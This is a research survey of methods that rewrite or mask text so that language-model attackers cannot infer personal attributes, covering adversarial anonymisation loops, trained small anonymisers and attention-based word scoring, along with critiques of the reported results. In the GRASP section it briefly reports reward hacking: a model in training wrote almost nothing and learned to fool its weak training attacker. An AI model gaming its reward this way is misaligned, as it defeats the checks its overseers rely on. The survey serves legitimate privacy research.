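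Surprise is an even poorer guide when the risk comes from a combination of ordinary facts. On *RAT-Bench*, the benchmark that estimates the chance of re-identification, the surprise score ranked revealing text above harmless text in 57% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. After Surprise Masking with a target of 1% of the text, an attacker still identified the person in 90% of 200 transcripts. With Privacy Filter's scores and the same target, the figure was 45%.

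### Words that point to a person

A better question than how rare a word is might be how much it reveals about the fact in need of protection. A method published by Sánchez and Batet in 2016, which Papadopoulou and colleagues describe, measures this by counting how often a term and the protected person or entity occur together on the web:

mutual information = log₂ [p(term and entity) / (p(term) × p(entity))]

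If 1% of all web pages mention Edinburgh but 80% of pages about a castle's gun do, the score is log₂(80 / 1), or about 6.3 bits. If 1% of pages about bikes mention Edinburgh, "bike" scores 0, so a threshold can separate the two. But the method works only if it is given the fact to protect and looks up "castle" and "gun" together. It also relies on counting web pages, and few may mention an ordinary forum user.

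Papadopoulou and colleagues compared five risk indicators for choosing which spans to hide. All five start with spans that a person or a recogniser has already marked.

- The first hides a span, has a language model predict it from the rest of the document, and feeds the resulting probabilities and the span's category to a classifier that has learned from human masking decisions.
- Span classification adds the words of the span itself to that classifier.
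- Perturbation hides one span and measures how much harder another becomes to predict. In a biography of an American television producer, the model gave "American" a probability of 99%. With "television producer" hidden, this fell to 13%.
- Sequence labelling trains a model on complete documents to imitate the annotators' decisions, so it can use the words around each span.
- Web search looks up the person's name and the span separately, and flags the span if the same page turns up in both sets of top 20 results.

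The table shows how closely each method matched the annotators on the court judgments when it started from spans that people had marked. As before, an identifier counts as hidden only if every mention of it is gone.

| Indicator | Precision | Direct identifiers hidden | Quasi-identifiers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide every marked span | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probabilities | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
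| Span classification | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Perturbation | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sequence labelling | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Web search | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Probability alone helped little in choosing which words to hide. The first classifier's most useful input was the span's category, and in the judgments, the words that annotators hid were about as predictable overall as those they kept. In the Wikipedia biographies, the hidden and kept words differed clearly in predictability, and the same classifier reached a precision of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for hiding everything.

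Perturbation is the only one of the five designed to measure how details support one another, but it hid nearly everything. The researchers had chosen its threshold to maximise the sum of precision and the two recall scores, which rewards hiding too much. Web search was almost always right when it flagged something, but it missed nearly all the quasi-identifiers, probably in part because the researchers searched for one span at a time. A version that counted search results instead of comparing pages did no better than hiding everything.

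Sequence labelling gave the best balance, but it was trained on 1,014 annotated judgments, and most organisations have nothing comparable for their own texts. When the recogniser also had to find the spans, precision fell to 0.82 and recall on quasi-identifiers to 0.90. All these scores measure agreement with annotators, who may also overlook clues. The indicators only rate spans that are already marked, so they would not rate the castle's gun unless the first step had picked it out.

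### Choosing words by eye

*Beyond PII* tested whether people notice clues that software misses, in a study of 240 adults in the United States in the summer of 2025. The researchers took 32 short texts from SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented users, and chose each one to reveal a single personal fact. Every participant saw four texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. The researchers then revealed the correct attribute and asked the participant to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it.

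Participants rated the correct attribute as "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Random answers would have scored 40%, since two of the five options on the scale counted as correct. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

The participants' rewrites stopped the inference in 28% of cases, even though they knew which fact to hide. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details in messages to chatbots, found something to change in 78% of the texts. In those texts, it blocked the inference 24% of the time when it inserted placeholders and 12% of the time when it used vaguer wording. The participants may have tried less hard than they would have with their own secrets, but they also had an advantage over forum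 users, who normally aren't told which fact their text reveals.

The researchers also sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting words and 67% for generalising. These rates can't be compared with the overall 28%, because the researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The ranking still makes sense, since a paraphrase can easily preserve the clue. One text mentioned that "folks respected me driving them around more" after the writer turned 30, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the mention of driving to "when I gave them rides", and the model still identified the job correctly. ChatGPT changed it to "when interacting with them", and the inference failed.

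## Rewriting the whole text with feedback from a model attacker

The participants in *Beyond PII* probably failed so often because they couldn't tell which words revealed the fact. An attacker model's explanations of its guesses can identify these words. Adversarial anonymisation, which Staab and colleagues proposed in 2024, passes the explanations to a second model that edits the text.

### How the loop works

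The user supplies a text, a list of attributes to protect and a maximum number of rounds. Each round has two steps:

1. The attacker model reads the current text and tries to infer every attribute on the list. For each one, it writes out its reasoning, gives its three best guesses and rates its certainty from one to five.
2. The editing model receives the same text along with the guesses and the reasoning. It briefly explains what it will change, then writes out a new version of the whole text, which goes back to the attacker.

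The loop stops when the attacker can no longer infer any of the attributes or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. One language model can act as both attacker and editor, with a different prompt for each. Neither is given earlier versions of the text. That makes sense for the attacker, because an outsider would see only the finished version, but it also means the editor can't restore a harmless detail it cut two rounds earlier.

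In one of the paper's examples, the writer praises Belgian beer, uses the word "yebo" and mentions "our bottle stores". GPT-4 inferred South Africa, mainly because "yebo" is Zulu for "yes". The editor changed "yebo" to "indeed" and "our bottle stores" to "local stores", and cut the coastal winds and the sunset. The attacker then guessed the United States, Canada and Australia. Azure's software had masked "Belgian", "afternoon" and "stores" but kept "yebo", so its version still revealed the country. The editor's version still mentions "a principal's dilemma", which reveals the writer's job, but the editor was hiding only location in this example.

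The editor is instructed to change as little as possible and to generalise without inventing anything. "My husband and I" may become "my partner and I", or just "I", but not "my wife and I". Nothing enforces these instructions, because the editor returns a complete text and the loop accepts it without checking it. In the beer comment, the attacker had noted that a taste for Hoegaarden, a Belgian beer sold worldwide, didn't point to any particular place. The editor still removed the brand and changed "Belgian beers" to "international beers".

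### Results against GPT-4

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 of the 520 PersonalReddit profiles, leaving out those longer than about 700 words. The final attacker, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, correctly inferred 86.7% of the private facts from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure's masking. When GPT-4 also ran the loop, the attacker's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Even after five rounds, the rewritten comments had a higher average utility than the comments masked by Azure, which scored 0.76. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

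When the researchers checked with other attackers, the results from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B closely matched GPT-4's for the first four rounds. By the fifth, GPT-4's estimate of its own protection was about 4% too high. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B recovered noticeably fewer facts throughout, so a test using either would have made the method look safer than it was.

The attacker's feedback accounts for much of the improvement. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same editing prompt for five rounds but withheld the attacker's guesses, the final attacker's accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with feedback. Two rounds with feedback gave better privacy and better utility than five without it.

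Rewording alone, using the 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model Dipper, slightly improved privacy and badly damaged utility. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) gives the example "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", whose author wants to hide that they develop software. Azure masked nothing, and Dipper changed "code" to "program", which still suggests a developer. On a set of synthetic comments, Dipper lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 62.5% to 55.5%.

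The loop was much better at hiding cities than countries. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the Reddit profiles, grouped by how precise the recorded location was.

| Recorded location | Azure | Loop, 1 round | Loop, 2 rounds | Loop, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 59.2% | 61.8% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| State | 14.3% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| City | 24.6% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 1.3% |

References to a city tend to be specific, so an editor can find and remove them. Hints of a country are often vaguer and may be spread throughout the text. Naming only the country doesn't count as a correct guess, so the 1.3% doesn't mean that the country was safe for those users.

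Human raters strongly preferred the rewritten texts to the ones masked by Azure. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the rewritten texts 0.73 for meaning and 0.89 for readability, and the masked texts 0.47 and 0.38. They accepted 93% of the rewritten texts as replacements for the original, but only 37% of the masked ones. However, the masked texts had rows of asterisks in place of the hidden words. Labels such as [CITY] would have given readers more information, so the study probably understates how well masking can preserve a text.

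### Meaning lost round by round

The raters saw texts from the first three rounds, and their scores for meaning fell from 0.79 to 0.73 to 0.67. Another of the paper's examples shows how this happens. A 45-year-old from Texas remembers teased bangs, neon windbreakers, shoulder pads and looking like a "less-talented Madonna". GPT-4 first guessed that the writer was 43. After one edit it guessed 38, which is too far off to count as correct. The loop continued, and the next edit removed the big hair and the Spice Girls, but the guess moved back to 42. After the third edit the guess was 28, but the comment had lost nearly everything that made it funny, because the windbreakers and shoulder pads had become "certain fashion choices" and Madonna a "pop culture figure".

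Later rounds also tend to achieve less. The attacker's accuracy fell by almost 14 points a round over the first three rounds and by less than two points a round after that. Some of the guesses that stay correct are based on no evidence. In one edited comment about a bad haircut, the attacker found no sign of the writer's sex, rated its certainty at one out of five and correctly guessed "male". More rounds can't do much about guesses like this, but the editor may keep removing words.

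### When small models run the loop

Anyone who runs the loop on GPT-4 discloses the original text to OpenAI. Running a model on the user's own computer avoids this. Llama 3.1 70B came close to GPT-4 in the 2024 tests, but it is too large for most personal computers. Models with seven or eight billion parameters fit more easily.

In December 2025, *Look Twice before You Leap* reported a test on the 525 synthetic conversations in which Llama 3 8B was both rewriter and attacker for up to ten rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the final attacker and the judge of utility. The final attacker's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 19.5%, but the rewritten texts scored only 3.5 out of 10 for meaning, while still scoring 8.9 for readability. The researchers call this loss of meaning in fluent text "utility collapse".

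They blame it largely on "ghost leaks", guesses that the attacker has made up or that are too slight to matter. The editor treats each one as a real leak and removes more text. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 6.9 for preserving meaning, while DeepSeek's own model, with 685 billion parameters, scored only 5.4 when it ran the loop.

The proposed remedy is to ask what each round costs:

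price of a round = utility lost in the round / attack accuracy removed in the round

Suppose the first round lowers utility from 1.00 to 0.93 and attack accuracy from 0.44 to 0.30. The ratio of utility lost to the reduction in attack accuracy is 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.5. If the sixth round lowers utility from 0.80 to 0.76 and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.19, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4, eight times as high. When a round responds only to ghost leaks, it barely reduces accuracy, so the ratio has no upper limit.

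The researchers' system, RLAA, doesn't calculate this trade-off while it runs, because small models are bad at such fine numerical distinctions. Instead, RLAA adds a third part, the arbitrator, which checks the attacker's reasoning and rates each leak as high, medium, low or invalid. The editor receives only the leaks that pass this check, and the loop stops when none do. The idea is that a small model can check an argument more reliably than it can produce one.

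With the arbitrator, Llama's score for meaning doubled to 7.1, while the attacker's accuracy rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%. On 885 real Reddit posts that disclose health conditions, the attacker's accuracy fell from 15.9% to 11.4% and the score for meaning rose from 5.4 to 6.9. Human annotators who checked the Llama arbitrator's decisions found that it caught 95% of the genuine leaks, but that only 58% of the leaks it passed on for editing were genuine. The arbitrator therefore still causes a good deal of needless editing, though much less than a loop without it.

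### Training a small model to attack and edit

Kim and colleagues instead train the small model for the job. In their method, SEAL, GPT-4o first runs up to three rounds of the loop on comments by 275 of the 300 invented people in SynthPAI. They save every version of each comment, along with the attacker's guesses and a utility rating. They then train Llama 3 8B on these records to edit texts, infer attributes and rate edits.

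Each editing example is a pair of versions in which the later one has at least equal utility and better privacy, meaning that the attacker infers fewer attributes, or the same number with less confidence. In a second stage, training on two edits of the same text makes the model more likely to produce the better one. After training, the model can run the whole loop on the user's computer. GPT-4o has processed only comments by invented people.

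The researchers tested SEAL on comments by the other 25 people, with GPT-4 as the attacker. The attacker's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 39.1% after one round and 26.3% after three. When GPT-4o ran the loop, accuracy fell to 43.4%, apparently after a single round. On 500 harder texts, which imply the facts through context, SEAL needed two rounds to overtake GPT-4o. After three rounds, SEAL had reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 50.5%.

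The averages hide large differences between attributes. On the first set, three rounds cut accuracy on location to 0.7% and on occupation to 7.9%. Accuracy on sex fell to 49.2%, about chance level. But accuracy on age rose from 40.6% to 45.5%, possibly because an attacker with no clues guesses a typical age for a forum user, which will often be within five years of the truth.

SEAL turned the sentence about debugging into "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!" This hides the job but loses the joke. SEAL did much worse in the tests for *Look Twice before You Leap*, with a utility of 0.46 on the synthetic conversations. The researchers suggest that it had learned from GPT-4o how to edit but not when to stop. Their table gives SEAL 9.3 out of 10 for meaning and 1.5 for readability. The two scores are probably swapped, since the edited texts shared very little wording with the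 originals.

Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, also train Llama 3.1 8B on records of the loop, but they change the loop first. DeepSeek-V3 compares failed and successful edits of the same text and writes general lessons for later edits. If a round reduces word overlap with the original by more than a set amount, the next prompt includes a warning to preserve more. After training the small model on these records, they train it further against its own attacks, with a reward that weights privacy and utility equally.

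On 200 synthetic samples, an attacker that the paper's main text doesn't name correctly inferred 36.3% of the attributes after AgentStealth, compared with 43.3% after an untrained Llama ran the ordinary loop and 60.9% after Azure. The paper's headline improvement of 12.3% is relative; the difference from the ordinary loop is seven percentage points. Nearly all of AgentStealth's advantage came from training on the records, and the practice stage added only about one point. When DeepSeek-V3 ran both loops without training, the lessons and warnings improved privacy by only 0.7 points but raised utility from 0.65 to 0.69.

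Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, start from SEAL's first training stage and replace the second with reinforcement learning. For each text, the model writes eight different edits. A frozen copy of the model attacks and rates each one, and training makes the edits with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

privacy score = 0.7 × (1 − attributes guessed / attributes protected) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence)

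reward = 0.9 × privacy score + 0.1 × utility

If the attacker confidently guesses two of eight attributes, with an average confidence of 0.5, the privacy score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. With a utility of 0.8, the reward is about 0.69.

A model in training tends to exploit flaws in its reward, so the researchers added safeguards. An edit gets a reward of −1 if its utility is below 0.55, or if it is less than half or more than twice the length of the original. Without the length rule, the model learned to write almost nothing. The privacy score also counts every confident guess the attacker makes, right or wrong. When only correct guesses counted, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the weak attacker it trained against, and a stronger attacker could still guess correctly.

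Even so, the formula gives privacy much more weight than utility. In the example above, hiding one more attribute would add about 0.08 to the reward, while a fall in utility from 0.80 to the minimum of 0.55 would subtract only 0.025. The results in the table reflect this. GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is both the attacker and the judge of meaning. SEAL and GRASP each have two rows, one for the round with the best balance of privacy and utility and one for the most private round.

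| Method | Accuracy, main set | Meaning, main set | Accuracy, hard set | Meaning, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.94 | 73.4% | 0.90 |
| Dipper | 53.8% | 0.85 | 70.7% | 0.89 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 0.60 | 42.0% | 0.57 |
| SEAL, most private | 24.4% | 0.47 | 36.9% | 0.45 |
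| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

GRASP reached the lowest accuracy on both sets, but its most private edits of the hard texts kept only 0.36 of the meaning. The paper's overall utility for those edits is still 0.71, because the average includes a readability score of 0.95. At their best-balanced rounds on the main set, GRASP and SEAL are almost level on both accuracy and meaning, and GRASP's better overall score comes mostly from inventing less. On the hard set, GRASP's best-balanced round is close to SEAL's most private one, so part of GRASP's apparent lead comes from when each method stops. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh repeated the comparison with Qwen3 and GPT-OSS as judges, and GRASP had the higher overall score on both sets each time.

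A full round of GRASP takes 13.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the loops that use online models. Its training covers only SynthPAI's eight attributes, so hiding an illness or a political opinion would need new training data.

### Telling the editor what to keep

The plain loop specifies what to hide but not what the text will be used for. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) addresses this with a system called RUPTA. Its test case is a recruitment service that needs to classify people by occupation without learning who they are. RUPTA therefore has to preserve occupation, which most of the other tests treat as a secret.

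RUPTA has three parts. A privacy evaluator lists its best guesses at the person's identity. If the true identity is on the list, the evaluator reports its rank and explains which clues led there. A utility evaluator rates how confidently the text can still be matched to the right occupation. An optimiser then edits the text, using a record of earlier versions and their scores. Privacy takes strict priority, so the optimiser works on utility only once the true identity is off the list. A longer list gives stronger protection because the true identity has to rank lower before the optimiser can work on utility.

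The attacker, described in the main text only as a state-of-the-art language model, identified everyone from the original celebrity biographies. With both methods run on GPT-4, it identified 52.9% of people after the plain loop and 52.7% after RUPTA. A separate classifier assigned the right occupation to 92.0% of the plain loop's texts and 96.0% of RUPTA's. This gap was wider on Reddit conversations, where the classifier was right for 21.3% of the plain loop's texts and 35.8% of RUPTA's, while the attacker's accuracy was about 35% after either method. The classifier was right for 58.5% of the original Reddit texts, so RUPTA still lost much of the information it was meant to keep. RUPTA must also be given both the secret and the correct occupation in advance.

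*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, February 2026) leaves the model unchanged and improves its instructions. The process starts with one sentence asking for an anonymised text. The model tries the instructions on a few examples and uses the scores to propose a revision. A revision that scores better joins a pool, and the process drops any instructions that another set beats on both privacy and utility. Later rounds add detailed feedback on what went wrong. The process needs 222 labelled examples and 1,500 model calls per task. The user can then read several finished prompts, some more protective than others, and choose one.

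Gemini 2.5 Flash was the attacker for the inference tasks. On SynthPAI, it inferred the target attribute from 77.5% of the texts that Qwen3-30B had edited with its improved prompt, but from only 36% when GPT-5 ran the adversarial loop. However, the prompted version kept far more of the original wording, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.94 against 0.58. Mistral Small gives a fairer comparison because it ran both methods. Its improved prompt protected privacy slightly better than the loop, with attack success of 61.3% against 64.7%, and kept clearly more of the wording, with ROUGE-1 of 0.77 against 0.68.

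On the court judgments of the Text Anonymization Benchmark, privacy is measured by how many of the spans marked by annotators are hidden. Qwen with its improved prompt hid 92.3% of them, and the GPT-5 loop hid 59.9%. The loop was designed to prevent guesses about a person, so it is at a disadvantage when the task is to remove every marked date and case number.

One SynthPAI comment from these tests recommends charity shops and cooking ahead for "busy uni days", which reveals that the writer has been to university. Mistral rewrote most of the comment and changed the phrase to "hectic academic days". Its version had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.52, and the attacker still inferred the writer's education. Gemma wrote "busy school days", and the attacker inferred it from that as well. Qwen changed the phrase to "busy weekdays" and left nearly everything else alone. Its version scored 0.87, and the attacker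 guessed wrong.

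## Scoring words by how much an attacker relies on them

To hide a fact by changing a single phrase, as Qwen did, an editor has to identify the words the attacker's guess depends on. The adversarial loop identifies them by prompting the attacker to explain its guess. Another method is to score every word by how much it contributes to the guess.

### Removal, gradients and attention

The most direct method is to delete a word, run the attack again and see how much less likely the guess becomes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence in this way: a piece of text influences a model's answer if removing it makes that answer less probable. As a formula,

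removal score = ln(probability of the guess with the full text / probability without the word)

Suppose an attacker reads the comment about the castle that fires its gun at lunch and gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.80. These invented figures show how deleting one word at a time might change that probability.

| Word deleted | Probability of Edinburgh | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| gun | 0.10 | 2.08 |
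| castle | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| lunch | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| nurse | 0.80 | 0 |
| jump | 0.84 | −0.05 |

"Gun" ranks first, although it contributed little to the surprise score. "Bike", which the surprise score ranked too high, would score about zero here. "Jump" has a negative score because removing it makes the attacker slightly more confident in Edinburgh.

Removal needs an extra attack for every word, or 21 for this short comment. It also underrates clues that repeat each other, since deleting one leaves the other in place. And a text with a gap may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of the change in output may be caused by the gap itself. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats such scores as valid only if the model's training included masked text.

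Gradients make the repeated attacks unnecessary, because a single backward pass through the model computes them for every token. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the score of the guess would change if those numbers changed slightly.

Slight changes can mislead, though. Suppose that raising a clue from zero to half strength lifts the attacker's score from 0 to 0.9, and that the other half adds nothing. At full strength the slope is zero, so the plain gradient misses the clue completely. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, average the slope along the whole path from a blank text to the real one:

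integrated gradient = (full strength − blank) × average slope along the path

The average slope for this clue is 0.9, and so is its score. However, in tests on hateful posts, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients often concentrated on a few explicit toxic keywords and overlooked words that mattered because of their context. A privacy tool with the same weakness might flag "nurse" but miss the reference to the castle.

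Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. As it processes each token, it draws information from earlier tokens, and the weights specify how much it takes from each. A model does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so each token has 1,024 sets of weights, and a scoring method has to choose among them or combine them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, first looks for the head in the last layer that contributes most to the answer, then uses only that head's weights.

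Scoring words by gradients or attention requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI and Google don't offer for GPT-4o or Gemini. A user worried about attackers who use those models has to compute the scores on an open model and hope that the closed model relies on the same words.

### How TRACE works

TRACE, which Yan and colleagues published in February 2026, adds attention scores to the adversarial loop. Each round has four steps:

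1. Llama 2 7B reads the comments, followed by a question about one attribute, such as the writer's income. TRACE looks at the final layer and takes the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to each token of the comments. At that point the model is about to answer.
2. TRACE adds up the weights of the tokens in each word and lists the K words with the highest totals. K is 10 for the synthetic conversations and 30 for SynthPAI.
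3. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o guesses the attribute and then writes an inference chain, a step-by-step explanation that quotes the words behind each step.
4. The same model edits the comments, with the guess, the word list and the chain in its prompt.

The rounds end when the attacker's certainty falls below 2, when the text stops changing, or after five rounds. The ordinary loop, used for comparison, follows the same rules.

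Adding up the weights favours words that the model splits into several tokens. If "WaldGänger" consists of three tokens with weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, its total of 0.06 is higher than the 0.04 of a single-token word like "swiss". This may help, because rare words split more often and tend to reveal more, but it also raises the scores of long harmless words.

Both of these words come from one of the paper's examples, a comment about cutting one's own hair to avoid Zürich barbershop prices. For the attribute of income, the inference chain picked out the remarks about money, including "having high income". The attention list included "swiss", "CH" and "WaldGänger", a German word the chain had missed. Yan and colleagues conclude that the list is good at catching cultural hints. However, they name only these three words from a list of at least ten, so the example doesn't show how many of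 the others were harmless.

The chain may also not reflect how the model arrived at its guess, because TRACE gives the model that guess and asks it to construct an explanation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors in statements of this kind: leaving out something that influenced the answer (omission) and listing something that didn't (false attribution). Removing words could test a chain for both errors, but Yan and colleagues judge the chain only by its effect on the edited text.

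### What the word list adds

The table compares TRACE with the ordinary loop. The figures are the percentages of facts that the attacker guessed correctly.

| Texts | Editor | Attacker | Original | Loop | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 67.62 | 37.14 | 26.86 |
| Synthetic conversations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 71.24 | 39.05 | 28.38 |
| Synthetic conversations | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.38 | 37.71 | 33.90 |
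| Synthetic conversations | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 67.62 | 27.05 | 25.14 |
| Synthetic conversations | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.24 | 25.71 | 26.67 |
| Synthetic conversations | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.38 | 26.29 | 23.81 |
| SynthPAI | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 70.64 | 45.93 | 40.73 |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 70.64 | 41.90 | 33.93 |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.54 | 43.87 | 34.74 |
| Real Reddit comments | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 78.57 | 41.43 | 30.00 |

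TRACE helped GPT-3.5 a good deal. On the synthetic conversations, TRACE's advantage over the loop mostly disappeared when GPT-4o did the editing, and when GPT-4o was also the attacker, TRACE protected five fewer facts out of 525 than the loop did. A strong editor may find the clues in a short text without help. On SynthPAI, GPT-4o still gained eight or nine points, perhaps because pointing out the right words helps more in a longer collection of comments. The real comments, which the researchers gathered and labelled themselves, are weaker evidence. Every percentage for that set is a multiple of 1/70, so it probably contains only 70 facts, and the 11-point gap amounts to eight facts.

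These gains came with lower utility, which a language model rated on meaning, readability and invented content. The paper gives enough detail to separate the effect of the chain from that of the word list when GPT-3.5 is both editor and attacker on the synthetic conversations.

| Method | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 37.14% | 91.66 |
| TRACE without the word list | 31.43% | 86.83 |
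| Full TRACE | 26.86% | 80.83 |

The inference chain lowered accuracy by 5.71 points and utility by 4.83, a loss of about 0.85 points of utility for each point of protection. Adding the word list lowered accuracy by another 4.57 points and utility by another 6.00, or about 1.31 points of utility for each point of protection. If the list had identified exactly where to cut, it should have reduced utility less per point of protection than the chain did. Part of the difference may be because the list was added after the easier leaks had been removed. Still, the result doesn't fit a claim of word-level precision.

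The list may work simply by prompting the editor to change more. A control with ten random words would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. When the list was used without the chain, accuracy was 33.33% with five words, 31.62% with ten and 34.10% with 15. Yan and colleagues explain that five words give the editor too little guidance and that 15 add noise. The results for five and 15 words differ from the ten-word result by nine and 13 facts, respectively. The researchers chose the list length, K, on the same conversations they used for the main test, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

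The editing prompt also works against precision. It keeps the loop's instruction to change as little as possible, but ends with a note that the model must not copy the comments verbatim and "must rewrite or paraphrase them". In one example, TRACE had to hide only the writer's sex in an 85-word comment by "a bloke in Montreal" about his teenage love of James Bond. It rightly changed "bloke" to "a person", but it also changed Montreal to "a city", "flicks" to "films", "cool gadgets" to "different possibilities" and "tbh" to "to be honest", and removed Bond and Sean Connery. Removing Bond has some justification because the attacker had cited him as a hint, but there was no such reason to expand "tbh".

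For GPT-4o, the paper reports that TRACE nearly matched the loop's utility (86.65 against 88.29) while cutting the attacker's accuracy from 39.05% to 28.38%, and it presents this as the benefit of a more capable editor. But in the first table, those two accuracies are for texts that GPT-3.5 edited and GPT-4o attacked. If the utility scores belong to GPT-4o's own edits, the matching accuracies are 25.71% for the loop and 26.67% for TRACE, which makes TRACE slightly worse on both utility and privacy. If the scores belong to GPT-3.5's edits, they conflict with the 91.66 and 80.83 reported for that editor, unless a different judge scored them. Either way, the row can't support the claim that a stronger editor gives TRACE's extra protection with little loss of utility.

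The protection also looks weaker if the attacker can guess more than once. GPT-3.5's first three guesses included the right answer for 56.38% of the facts after full TRACE, compared with 64.38% after the ordinary loop.

### Results by attribute

Yan and colleagues also report accuracy for each attribute, with Llama 2 13B as the attacker.

| Attribute | Original | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 73.61% | 6.94% |
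| Place of birth | 83.75% | 15.00% |
| Occupation | 51.06% | 17.02% |
| Relationship status | 57.14% | 28.57% |
| Age | 36.36% | 23.64% |
| Education | 16.00% | 14.67% |
| Income | 51.25% | 41.25% |
| Sex | 79.25% | 52.83% |

The researchers single out sex and income as attributes that editing can't fully protect, because an attacker has so few options. The raw accuracy for sex, 52.83%, is misleading because a random guess would be right about half the time. If half the people in the test were women, the attacker kept (52.83 − 50) / (79.25 − 50), or about 0.10, of its advantage over chance after editing. The paper doesn't give the actual split, and if it was 60 to 40, always guessing the more common sex would have been right 60% of the time. The percentages fit a sample of 53 people, so a single guess moves the result by nearly two points.

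For income, the attacker chose from five brackets, so chance would be 20% if they were equally common. The attacker would then have kept more of its advantage over chance, however, at (41.25 − 20) / (51.25 − 20) = 0.68. Unequal brackets would raise the chance level and lower this figure, but TRACE probably still left much of the information about income in the text. The attacker, Llama 2 13B, was also a relatively weak one, a small model from 2023.

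### Does attention show what a model relies on?

TRACE reads the final layer because Yan and colleagues think it best reflects how the model makes an inference. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention can support such claims. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two early findings against it. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often disagree with gradients, and that one can often change the weights a lot without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that a weight helps predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predict this better.

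Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that such results don't fully rule out attention as an explanation. They also point out that most of the early evidence came from older models that classify text, while their own experiments use models that generate it. Inserting commas between clauses helped the models predict later words. They then made the models pay more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation without changing the text. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but performance didn't change in two models and seemed to get worse in a third, while gains and losses roughly cancelled out in a fourth.

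This is a reason to be cautious about equating attention with importance, but the evidence is limited. The largest model tested had 3.2 billion parameters, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, although they looked for its effects much further away. They also changed all heads and layers at once, while TRACE uses only the last layer.

A second problem is that models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they mean. Dangal and Shakya found this by accident in one Llama model, where attention to tokens 100 places back was 3.7 times as strong as attention to tokens five places back, because that position coincided with the start of the text. TRACE's formula puts the user's comments before the question, so the opening words could rank highly just because of their position, unless a special start marker absorbs the extra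 attention.

The best evidence for TRACE is a direct test of the signal it uses. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) scored the tokens in a prompt by several methods, then checked the scores by blanking tokens. If a method has found the tokens the model relies on, blanking the top-ranked ones should make the correct answer much less probable, and keeping only those should preserve its probability. The table gives the answer's probability with only the top-ranked tokens kept minus its probability with them blanked, averaged over different numbers of tokens, for Llama 3.1 8B. Higher is better.

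| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention from the last token | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over the model | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| The paper's own method | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

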